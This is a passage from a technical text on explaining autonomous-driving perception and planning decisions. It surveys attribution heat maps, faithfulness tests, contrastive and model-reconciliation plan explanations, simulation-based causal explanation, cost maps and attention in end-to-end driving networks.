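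Most heat maps are hard to check because nobody knows the true reason for the output. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided this problem by training a detector on images with a cue they had added themselves, a colored dot on the corner of the box around every fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE heat map correctly highlighted the dot. This is better evidence than a map that merely looks sensible, though a bright, isolated dot is easy to find.

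### Lidar points and combined sensors

Lidar needs a different kind of mask because its data is scattered points rather than a grid of pixels. The points also thin out with distance. In KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, a car 10 meters away fills about four times as many small cubes of space as a car 50 meters away. A mask that barely affects the nearer car could erase the farther one.

Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, divided space into 20-centimeter cubes and randomly kept or removed all the points in each cube together. They gave cubes farther from the sensor a higher chance of being kept, and they moved and rotated the grid between runs so that the same points didn't always share a cube. A point's importance is the average similarity between the original detection and the closest detection in each run that kept the point. The similarity measure has separate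 terms for the box's position, size and orientation. Analyzing one scene took 3,000 runs and about 50 seconds.

For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most in every detector the researchers tested. For cars, the PointPillars detector relied heavily on license plates, which reflect laser light strongly. When the researchers retrained it without reflectivity values, it relied more on the edges of the car, which suggests that the maps had correctly shown what the original was using. The maps also offered specific explanations for false detections. A dumpster mistaken for a car had a top edge that resembled roof rails, and a trailer mistaken for a car had a license plate.

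Many cars combine camera and lidar data inside one network, and after a mistake the engineer needs to know which sensor was responsible. Shapley values can answer this with the sensors as the players, which takes only four runs for two sensors. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, proposed a method that takes two passes. In the first, the network processes the full input while the software records how each nonlinear unit behaves, for example whether it is on or off. The second pass fixes those units in their recorded states, which makes the network linear. Its output then splits exactly into three parts:

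*F*(camera, lidar) = *F̂*(camera, 0) + *F̂*(0, lidar) + *F̂*(0, 0)

Here *F̂* is the network with its units fixed, and 0 stands for an empty input.

To test the split in a camera-radar network, the researchers replaced the radar data with data from an unrelated scene. The new radar part had a correlation of only 0.05 with the old one, while the camera part stayed the same, with a correlation of 1.00. The camera result was expected, because once the units are fixed, the camera part can't depend on the radar data. When SHAP divided the output between the sensors, the correlation for the unchanged sensor was only about 0.7. In a camera-lidar network, the separation was weaker. After the researchers replaced the camera data, the new camera part still had a correlation of 0.44 with the old one.

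Even though the sum is exact, the camera part isn't necessarily what the network would output with the lidar switched off, because many of the units would be in different states without lidar data. The third part, which belongs to neither sensor, contains interactions between them, and Park and colleagues note that it can detect some vehicles by itself.

### Objects the detector missed

A missed pedestrian is the most dangerous perception error and the hardest to explain with a heat map. If the detector produced no box, there is no score to divide among the pixels and no output from which to compute a gradient.

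D-RISE can still produce a map because its target doesn't have to come from the detector. An engineer can draw a box around the missed person, label it "pedestrian" and use that as the target. Detectors usually generate many weak proposals and then filter out those with low confidence or too much overlap, so D-RISE may have proposals to compare with the target even when the final list is empty. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. The network had apparently picked up relevant features, so the failure probably happened later, perhaps in the filtering, in which case engineers would need to change the filter. If the map had highlighted nothing relevant, the network would more likely have never learned those features and would need new training data.

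This approach needs someone who already knows the object was there. Investigators know this after a crash, but a missed pedestrian has no entry to look up in an ordinary day's recordings. The map may also be unreliable when every proposal is a poor match, because all the weights are then close to zero and much of the pattern comes from chance differences between masks.

Researchers often leave out objects that the detector missed. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) sampled 6,000 labeled pedestrians from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD, and kept only those the detector found. Even with the confidence threshold at 0.001, this excluded 27% of the PIE sample and 21% of the JAAD sample.

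Another approach is to look for patterns across many misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labeled objects. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
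|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 |
| All, closer than 10 m | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| All, farther than 50 m | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

A pedestrian also counts as missed here if the box was badly placed or had a confidence below 0.3, so these figures don't mean that a car would be unaware of 37% of pedestrians.

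The researchers then trained a separate model to predict the outcome from an object's properties, and computed Shapley values for that model. They compared each object only with others at a similar distance, to avoid implausible cases such as a pedestrian 45 meters away returning as many lidar points as a nearby truck. The number of lidar points mattered most within 10 meters, the type of object from 10 to 30 meters, its size from 30 to 50 meters, and the distance itself beyond that.

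These values explain the separate model, which is only moderately accurate, not the detectors. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.69 overall and 0.45 for objects that only the camera detector found. But the patterns seem to be real. Cao and colleagues used them to map how reliable each sensor is at each location around the car, then added the map to four detectors that combine camera and lidar. Average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points, although the smallest gain was not statistically significant. A map of random values, which they tried in only one detector, slightly reduced accuracy.

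### Deletion and insertion tests

If a heat map is faithful, hiding the pixels it marks brightest should change the model's output quickly. A deletion test removes pixels from the image in order, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the model's score after each step. A smaller area under the resulting curve indicates a more faithful map. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the brightest pixels first, so a larger area is better.

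For detectors, the score has to cover both the box and the class. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes one version, which multiplies the IoU of the old and new boxes by the ratio of the new confidence to the old. If the IoU is 0.8 and the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to compare D-RISE with simpler methods on YOLOv3:

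| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE clearly did best on insertion, but on deletion it barely beat plain gradients. Schinagl and colleagues ran a similar test on lidar detections, removing points only from inside each box. Removing the most important points first degraded the detections faster than removing points at random. Some detections survived even the removal of every point in the box. The attribution maps showed that the detector was responding to the gap in the laser points on the ground around the object.

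One weakness of these tests is that removing pixels makes an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels were important. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes two attempts to fix this. Hooker and colleagues removed the supposedly important pixels, retrained the network on the altered images, and found that several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. But retraining produces a new network, so the result doesn't strictly apply to the one in the car. A later method, ROAD, keeps the altered images closer to ordinary ones. The results also depend on how many pixels the software removes at a time and what it replaces them with.

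Florez-Zela found another problem, which especially affects comparisons between strong and weak detections. He tested D-RISE on 300 pedestrians from each dataset, with YOLOv8s as the fixed detector. In PIE, the average deletion area was 0.083 for the least confident detections and 0.200 for the most confident. In JAAD, the figures were 0.039 and 0.161. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that explanations are most faithful for the least certain detections.

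The more likely reason is that the area is the average score along the curve, so a detection that starts at 0.2 can't have an area above 0.2 unless removing pixels raises its score, while one that starts at 0.8 can have a much larger area. The correlation between the starting score and the area was 0.76. Dividing the area by the starting score to correct for this gives unstable results for very weak detections.

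Florez-Zela instead compared pedestrians with similar starting scores. For scores from 0.2 to 0.8, the area was still 0.034 to 0.048 higher in PIE than in JAAD, so the explanations were less faithful on PIE's roads, even though the detector and the method were the same. A developer who has tested heat maps in one city can't assume that they will be equally faithful in another. The same study compared D-RISE with EigenCAM, a faster method that maps the strongest pattern of activity in one layer, regardless of class. The average area was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM.

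### Randomizing the network

A faithful explanation of a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests. The first compares the map from a trained network with the map from the same network after its weights are randomized. The second compares the map from a normally trained network with the map from one trained on shuffled labels, which could not have learned what the images show.

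Some widely used methods produced nearly the same map in every case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the version of the first test that randomizes the layers one after another, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps changed considerably, but guided backpropagation, a variant that gives cleaner pictures, produced a similar map even when no trained layer was left. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a simple program that uses no information about the network, produces images that resemble many heat maps. People find these maps convincing because they outline the object, but the outline isn't evidence of what the network used.

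*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods passed both tests fully. But the results weren't always clear-cut, because maps that looked almost identical differed on some numerical measures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only a digit on an empty background, there is nothing else to highlight, so maps from a trained and an untrained network will look alike even if the method works. The study used images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps then highlighted the object relevant to each task and differed from those of an untrained network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either.

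The objection weakens the case against particular methods, but passing the tests isn't sufficient, because a map can change with the network and still misrepresent it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors, because a map that stays the same whatever the network's weights are cannot help anyone debug the network. When Petsiuk and colleagues tried the first test on D-RISE, it passed, as its maps became unintelligible. That was to be expected, since D-RISE builds its maps from the detector's outputs, and a detector with random weights produces meaningless boxes.

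### What mathematical proofs rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which Oh cites, proves that attribution methods that are complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, however carefully researchers design them, though they need not fail every time. A method is linear if the shares it gives for the sum of two models equal the sums of the shares it gives for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The proof covers kinds of models that include ordinary neural networks.

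For example, suppose only the brightness of one patch matters, and two networks both score a black image 0.1 and the real image 0.6. Completeness requires the patch's share to be +0.5 for both networks. But if the patch becomes slightly brighter, the first network's score might rise to 0.65 while the second's falls to 0.55. The share depends only on the scores for the black and real images, so an engineer can't use it to predict which way the score will move. The theorem doesn't cover D-RISE, because D-RISE's values don't sum to a change in score, but that isn't evidence that D-RISE does better.

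*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem also arises in very simple models, when a single group of features is correlated. As a remedy, it assigns shares to groups of features. In the example of the person with the bicycle, the Shapley shares, added to the starting score of 0.10, predict 0.425 for the human shape alone, but the real score is 0.50. If the shape instead gets +0.40, the bicycle −0.05 and the combination of the two −0.15, the shares give all four scores correctly, and the engineer can see that the combination is the main cause of the low score.

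Correlated features also make attributions unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and complete. Completeness here refers to the ranking, not to the sum of the shares. A pedestrian's head and legs usually appear together, so one training run may produce a network that relies more on the head, and another may produce one that relies more on the legs, with similar accuracy. A heat map from before a software update is therefore weak evidence about the network after it. The same caution applies to Cao and colleagues' ranking, because the number of lidar points falls with distance. Comparing objects at similar distances reduces that correlation but doesn't remove it.

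Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than a complex attribution method. To test whether a bicycle lowers the pedestrian score, an engineer can paint the bicycle out of the recording in several ways, run the detector on each version and compare the scores. A heat map can help the engineer choose what to paint out first, even if its shares are wrong.

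## Explaining why a planner chose one maneuver over another

A car can detect and track everyone around it correctly and still choose a bad maneuver. The question is then usually why it chose one maneuver over another, such as braking rather than steering. A modular planner's choice is easier to explain than a detector's output, because an engineer can read the planner's inputs and rerun it with one of them changed.

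### Forcing the alternative

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions people ask about a plan: why the planner chose an action, why it didn't choose another, why its choice is more efficient or safer, why something can't be done, why the planner needs to make a new plan, and why it doesn't. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is a poor answer to the first question, since it is true of nearly every action in a plan.

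One proposed way to explain why the planner rejected an alternative is to run the plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, insert the user's action, and let the planner continue from there. The user can then compare the two plans.

The planner may undo the inserted action. If an engineer forces a car's planner to steer left, the new plan might steer left for a tenth of a second, return to the lane and brake. Forbidding a return to the earlier state doesn't fully solve this, because the planner can rejoin the original plan a few steps later. The engineer needs a stricter constraint, such as requiring the car to be in the left lane when it passes the obstacle.

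Even a proper comparison may not satisfy the user. In one example from Fox and colleagues, a planner controls two rovers and sends Rover 0 to sample a rock. A user asks why Rover 1 didn't do it. Without Rover 0's sampling action, the new plan takes 63 time units instead of 53, so the original is better. But Rover 1 now does all the work, and the user may well ask why. When the researchers required Rover 0 to take part, the planner had it drive to the rock and do nothing there. When they required it to achieve one of the mission's goals without sampling the rock, the planner found no plan. According to the problem description, Rover 0 couldn't reach the soil sample site and didn't carry the right camera, so sampling the rock was the only job it could do.

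Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned this idea into a general procedure. They first showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions, 151 of which were contrastive. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action at all. Another 35 were about why it used one action rather than another at a given point.

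The procedure translates each question into a constraint *φ* and adds it to the original planning problem Π:

Π′ = Π × *φ*

For the question "why brake rather than steer?", the constraint *φ* is the requirement to steer. Every plan for Π′ is also a valid plan for Π, so the user can compare the costs directly. If the answer raises another question, the user adds another constraint.

Krarup and colleagues tested the procedure on 840 constrained problems. The planner failed to solve 86 of them within the time limit, but for the rest the constraint usually added only a few seconds. In some cases the forced alternative was better than the original plan, and in one it took about a third less time. The planner had chosen the original only because its search hadn't found anything better, so it would have been false to explain the choice by saying the alternative was worse. Replanning revealed this,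 which is more useful to an engineer than a justification of the original plan.

The researchers also asked 20 people to use the system. Ten saw the original and new plans with their costs and highlighted differences, and the other ten saw only the plans. The first group's median response to statements that the explanations were satisfactory was "somewhat agree", and the second group's was "neutral". Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind the planner's decisions. The study was small, and it measured satisfaction rather than whether people understood the plan correctly.

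*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes contrastive explanation as still popular, partly because it is simpler than a full causal analysis. Hybrid systems combine discrete decisions with continuous change, as a car does when it picks a lane and adjusts its speed.

### Three trajectories and their costs

Consider again the car traveling at 12 m/s when a woman steps out from behind a van 30 meters ahead. Another car is approaching in the left lane. The planner compares three trajectories by adding up three costs, with invented weights:

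- Collision costs 1 point for each percentage point of estimated risk.
- Comfort costs 1 point for each m/s² of braking or sideways acceleration.
- Progress costs 1 point for every 4 meters lost over the next four seconds.

Braking at 3 m/s² takes the car 24 meters in that time instead of 48, so it gets a 6-point penalty for lost progress. The collision penalties depend on whether the system predicts that the woman will stand still or cross.

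| Trajectory | Comfort | Progress | Collision, standing | Total, standing | Collision, crossing | Total, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 90 | 90 |
| Brake | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 | **9** |
| Steer left | 2 | 0 | 40 | 42 | 45 | 47 |

The planner holds speed if she is predicted to stand still and brakes if she is predicted to cross. Its rules and weights are the same in both cases, but predicting that she will cross raises the collision cost of holding speed from 1 to 90. If the car held speed because she was predicted to stand still, and then hit her, the planner's choice would have been correct for that prediction, and the engineer would have to look for the fault in prediction or perception. Something similar happened in Tempe, where Uber's software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was.

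The reason for braking also depends on which alternative it is compared with. Braking has a collision penalty 90 points lower than holding speed, and a combined penalty for comfort and progress 9 points higher. Compared with steering, its collision penalty is 45 points lower and its combined penalty for comfort and progress is 7 points higher. Collision decides both comparisons, but the danger comes from different road users. Holding speed is dangerous because of the woman, while 40 of the 45 collision points for steering come from the oncoming car. If the left lane had been empty, steering would have totaled only 5 + 2 = 7 points, against 9 for braking, and the planner would have steered. So "because a woman was crossing" explains why the car didn't hold its speed, but not why it didn't steer.

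Prediction software usually gives probabilities instead of a single path. If the woman crosses with probability *q*, holding speed has an average penalty of 1 + 89*q*, and braking has a penalty of 9. Braking therefore has the lower penalty only when *q* is above 8/89, or about 9%. Suppose the logs show that *q* was 7% just before a crash. Then either the prediction was too low or the weights set the threshold for braking too high, and an engineer can check both.

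Comparing costs can't show that the weights are right. Fox and colleagues point out that users may judge a plan by a different measure from the planner's. For example, a passenger who cares only about arriving on time would rank braking last. Saying that the planner used another measure is a valid explanation, but it is up to the developers to decide whether it should have.

### Correcting the listener's beliefs

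Sometimes a plan seems strange because the person watching has different information from the planner. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a way of correcting that person's information. In the paper, a model consists of a starting state, a goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The planner uses the model *M*ᴿ, and the person watching has a different model, *M*ᴴ. The plan *π*\* has the lowest total cost in *M*ᴿ but not in *M*ᴴ.

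A complete explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M*ᴴ into a new model *M*′ for which

*C*(*π*\*, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′)

Here *C* is the cost of the plan and *C*\* is the cost of the lowest-cost plan. Each correction has to agree with the planner's model. In this approach, the best explanation is usually the smallest set of corrections that satisfies the equation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses essentially the same definition and describes finding an explanation as a search over the information the system could give the user.

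Suppose a passenger thinks that the woman by the van is standing still and that the left lane is empty. The passenger also has the speed limit wrong. With the costs from the previous example, each correction changes the passenger's view as follows:

| What the passenger learns | Hold speed | Brake | Steer left | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 2 | Hold speed |
| The woman is crossing | 90 | 9 | 7 | Steer left |
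| A car is coming | 1 | 9 | 42 | Hold speed |
| Both | 90 | 9 | 47 | Brake |

The smallest complete explanation is that the woman is crossing and a car is coming, since neither fact is enough by itself. The explanation leaves out the speed limit because correcting the planner's belief about it wouldn't change which trajectory looks best.

A small explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. Someone who doesn't know this will think tucking the arm wastes time. Explaining that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the step. But if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because it contains no separate step for lowering it. The explanation left out that tucking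 the arm also lowers the torso. A "monotonic" explanation includes enough facts that no later correction to the listener's understanding can make the plan look wrong.

In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten ways, the smallest complete explanations contained two or three corrections, and the smallest monotonic ones contained three to five. Finding explanations for one problem took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The longer wait might be acceptable after a crash, but not for a passenger who wants an answer during the trip.

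The method also assumes that the system knows what the listener believes, and that the listener can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. Krarup and colleagues avoid the first assumption by letting users ask their own questions. Size is also an imperfect guide to which explanation to give. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several smallest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are formally equivalent.

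A more serious problem for crash analysis is that the method treats the planner's model as correct and the person's as mistaken, when the reverse may be true. In Tempe, it would at times have "corrected" a witness who had seen the woman walking by telling them she was standing still. Engineers can still use the method if they consider that either the person or the car could be wrong wherever the plan depends on a correction. The explanation then also gives them a short list of possible faults.

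### Finding causes by simulation

Contrastive explanation needs someone to suggest an alternative, and model reconciliation needs a description of the listener's beliefs. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method called CEMA that needs neither. It looks for the circumstances that made the car's action more likely:

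1. Take the recorded scene and go back to a moment before the action.
2. Simulate 100 possible futures from that moment. Other vehicles' goals and paths vary according to the predictions, and the planner chooses the car's actions each time.
3. Record whether the action occurs in each future, and measure which factors occur along with it.
4. Put the strongest factors into sentences, using a program with fixed grammatical rules.

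Suppose the woman by the van crosses in 50 of the 100 futures. The car brakes in 46 of those and in 4 of the others, so her crossing raises the frequency of braking from 8% to 92%. The van also pulls away in 50 futures, but the car brakes in 25 of those and in 25 of the others. Her crossing is therefore a strong candidate for the cause, unlike the van's departure. To compare many factors at once, CEMA uses logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts the action from yes-or-no facts such as "this vehicle is slower than the car". CEMA then ranks the facts by their weights in the formula.

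CEMA also explains what the action was for. It averages time to the destination, collisions and acceleration over futures with the action, then subtracts the averages over futures without it. It gives the measure with the largest difference as the action's purpose.

The researchers applied CEMA to IGP2, a modular planner, in four simulated traffic scenes. In one, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA's explanation was that changing lanes would shorten the trip because the other vehicle would slow down to turn right. The causes it found agreed with explanations that IGP2's developers had written. When the scene was expanded to 20 vehicles, which gave 180 possible factors, CEMA still identified the most important causes.

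They then compared CEMA's explanations with human ones. In a first survey, 54 people watched animations of the scenes and wrote 408 explanations. In a second, 200 people each rated ten explanations per scene on a five-point scale. The ten were drawn from five by CEMA and the 25 best-rated human ones. The average rating was about 3.3. Human explanations scored 0.16 lower than CEMA's, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). When CEMA's explanations weren't marked in bold, the difference was 0.22, which was significant.

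Half of the participants reported their trust in self-driving cars before rating the explanations, and half reported it afterward. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. Gyevnar and colleagues present this as a positive effect of CEMA, but these participants had read a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA's alone. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars.

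These ratings measure plausibility. The better evidence for faithfulness is that CEMA reruns the actual planner and records what it does. But CEMA can only find causes among the factors its designers listed, which describe how vehicles move, so it would miss a cause such as a wet road or a wrong label. Factors that nearly always occur together are also hard to separate. A braking vehicle is usually also slower than the car, so the regression may give most of the weight to either fact.

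The simulated futures also have to be realistic. CEMA gives every goal that IGP2 treats as reachable at least a small chance of occurring, but it can't include a goal that the software doesn't have. Uber's 2018 software didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals. A simulation based on it might have contained few such crossings or none, and CEMA could not then have found that crossing mattered.

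CEMA's explanations can still reveal a questionable priority. In another scene, the car enters a junction without giving way, and the explanation is that stopping would have increased the time to the goal. Several participants said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously. Such an explanation could lead a developer to reconsider the weights. The same question of priorities can arise with real cars, such as Waymo's around school buses.

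### What a cost map shows

The methods so far work best with a planner that has separate costs or readable rules. Neural planners learn which maneuvers to favor from examples of human driving, so nobody writes down a cost for comfort or progress. Some produce readable intermediate outputs.

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2019) describes a network built at Uber's self-driving group and the University of Toronto. The network takes lidar data and a detailed road map as input. One branch outputs boxes around other vehicles and predicts where they will go. A second branch outputs a cost map for each of several moments over the next three seconds. Each cost map shows the area from above and gives every 20-centimeter square a number for how bad it would be for the car to be there.

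The planner generates many trajectories that the car could physically follow. For each trajectory *s*, it looks up the cost *c*ₜ at the car's position *s*ₜ at each moment *t* and adds up the results:

cost(*s*) = Σₜ *c*ₜ(*s*ₜ)

The car follows the trajectory with the lowest cost. In training, the network learns to give the human driver's trajectory a lower cost than randomly generated ones, without anyone labeling the squares with correct costs. The required difference is larger for trajectories that are far from the human's or break traffic rules.

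The cost map faithfully shows how the planner chose, because the planner uses only these costs to choose. If the car steers left instead of braking, an engineer can add up the costs along both trajectories and find which squares and moments made the difference. The engineer can also raise the cost of one area and see whether the choice changes, without running the network again. However, the map doesn't show why a square has a particular cost. A high cost two seconds ahead might come from a predicted collision, a solid yellow line or a habit of the human drivers in the training data.

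The boxes cannot reliably fill this gap because they are not an input to the cost map. Both branches start from the same internal features and then work separately, so the network could draw a box around a vehicle and still assign a low cost to its location. Even when the map shows a high cost where the other branch has drawn a vehicle, the vehicle may not be the reason.

Results from Zeng and colleagues suggest that the connection may be weak. They trained versions of the network with and without the detection task and measured how often the planned trajectory would hit another vehicle or break a traffic rule within three seconds.

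| Training | Collisions | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.42% | 3.85% |
| Planning and detection | 1.40% | 3.26% |
| Planning and detection, with a penalty for breaking traffic rules | 0.78% | 2.99% |

Learning to detect vehicles reduced traffic violations but hardly affected collisions. The version that had never learned to draw boxes around vehicles avoided them almost as well as the one that had, so it must have picked up the necessary information in some other way. Accurate boxes are therefore not evidence that the planner used them.

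The researchers also tried a cost map that anyone can read, which assigns 0 to the roads the car could take, 255 to detected objects and 100 to everything else. Its trajectories led to collisions in 2.21% of cases, nearly three times the rate of the best learned map. The learned costs have a real advantage over this map, but a planner with only three fixed costs is crude, and more careful hand-written costs might have done better.

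The network in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) predicts which areas other road users will occupy, and the planner uses this prediction explicitly as a cost. Because the cost changes with the prediction, an engineer can trace a rejected trajectory back to a predicted road user. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) extended learned cost maps to cars without lidar by computing the map from camera images alone. It then scores about a thousand fixed trajectories on that map.

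### Networks organized around the plan

Later networks produce more readable outputs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD (2023) as a turning point because it organized detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around planning. Developers train the parts together, so that perception learns to give more weight to the objects that matter for planning.

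An engineer can read UniAD's detected objects, map and predicted paths, which is a clear improvement over a network that outputs only a trajectory. But the parts communicate through "queries", lists of numbers that carry more information than the boxes and paths people see. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes this richer information as one of the design's benefits. However, it also means that the readable outputs show only part of what the planner receives.

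Some newer designs compute the object list and the trajectory side by side, so the list isn't a step toward the trajectory. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one of them, PARA-Drive, as fully parallel. The same paper describes VADv2, which learns a probability for each maneuver in a large fixed set. This brings back the list of rejected alternatives that most end-to-end networks lack. An engineer can see, for example, that braking had a probability of 60% and steering 30%, but not which road user or rule made braking more likely.

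Good planning may not require these readable parts. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a network that omits UniAD's chain of separate tasks and the hand-labeled 3D data they need. UAD's planned trajectories led to collisions within three seconds in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast.

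Both figures come from open-loop tests, which compare a planned trajectory with a recorded drive. The car never carries out its plan and other road users never react to it, so a low collision rate doesn't guarantee safe driving. Still, developers who want readable outputs can't assume the outputs will improve the driving, and may have to justify the extra labeling and computing time by how much the outputs help them find faults. How much they help depends on whether the trajectory changes when the readable output does.

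## Explaining the actions of end-to-end networks

When an end-to-end network outputs only a steering angle, an engineer has no object list to check and no rejected trajectories to compare. The engineer can still investigate by changing the image, the scene it shows, or the numbers inside the network, and then running the network again. Choosing what to change is hard because even a small camera image has thousands of pixels, and most changes would have no effect.

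### Attention followed by masking

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a network that takes a camera image 160 pixels wide and 80 high and predicts how sharply the human driver turned. Its first layers convert the image into a grid of 20 by 10 cells, with 64 numbers describing each cell. An attention layer then gives each of the 200 cells a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The network multiplies each cell's numbers by its weight before computing the steering. The weights can be drawn over the image as a heat map, which shows the parts of the image that the network weighted most heavily.

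A high weight means only that a cell's numbers reach the later layers, which may ignore them. For example, the attention layer may highlight roadside trees because road signs often appear there, even when there is no sign and the trees don't affect the steering. Kim and Canny therefore added a filter:

1. Scatter 500 random points over a series of images, with more points where attention is higher.
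2. Group nearby points into clusters.
3. Draw an outline around each cluster and black out the pixels inside it.
4. Run the network again and keep only the regions that turn out to matter.

The researchers used 16 hours of recorded driving, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather. The filter removed 62% of the highlighted regions in one dataset and 58% in another. The attention layer itself reduced accuracy very little. The table gives the average steering error on test recordings, with a range for three versions of the attention layer.

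| Dataset | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54° | 2.44° to 2.56° |
| HCE | 1.27° | 1.18° to 1.25° |
| Udacity | 4.12° | 4.15° to 4.19° |

Kim and Canny contrast this with an earlier system that computed readable quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and used only those to steer. They put its loss of accuracy at 40% or more.

The filter can discard regions that matter. It hides one region at a time, so if the left and right lane lines carry the same information, hiding either one may leave the steering unchanged, and the filter would drop both. The paper also describes the last step in two ways, as a test of whether the output changes and as a test of whether the predictions get worse. The difference matters for debugging because if a shadow pulls the car to the left, hiding it improves the steering, and the second test would discard the region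 the engineer is looking for.

### Whether attention is an explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain a network's predictions began with networks that process text. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so swapping in different weights afterward is weaker evidence than it seems. They added that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation.

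The best argument for attention is that its weights are part of the computation, whereas a method such as Grad-CAM produces its map afterward. If a cell in Kim and Canny's network has a weight near zero, its numbers contribute almost nothing to the steering, so attention can help rule regions out. This isn't completely reliable, though. The weights have to sum to 1, so a cell with a low weight can still slightly affect the weights of the others.

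Attention is much worse at showing which regions did matter. In a simplified case, a cell's effect on the steering is its weight multiplied by the turn its contents would cause at full weight. If a cell showing a tree has a weight of 0.6 but the tree would cause no turn, its effect is 0.6 × 0° = 0°. A cell showing a lane line that would cause a 10° turn, with a weight of 0.2, has an effect of 0.2 × 10° = 2°. The tree is three times as bright on the map, even though only the lane line affects the steering.

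Kim and Canny's results support the skeptics, since about three in five highlighted regions failed the masking test. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that ordinary attention maps for another driving network, ChauffeurNet, were "vague and verbose" and did not make it more interpretable. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) notes that a heat map may not satisfy the people developing a steering network. Attention is still an efficient way to choose which regions to mask, but the masking provides the evidence of whether those regions affect the network's output.

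### Braking because the brake light is on

Masking can show that a network responds to something in the image, but not that it should. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings. Networks trained this way are prone to causal confusion, in which they treat an effect of an action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to brake. Network A receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the recorded braking accurately, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

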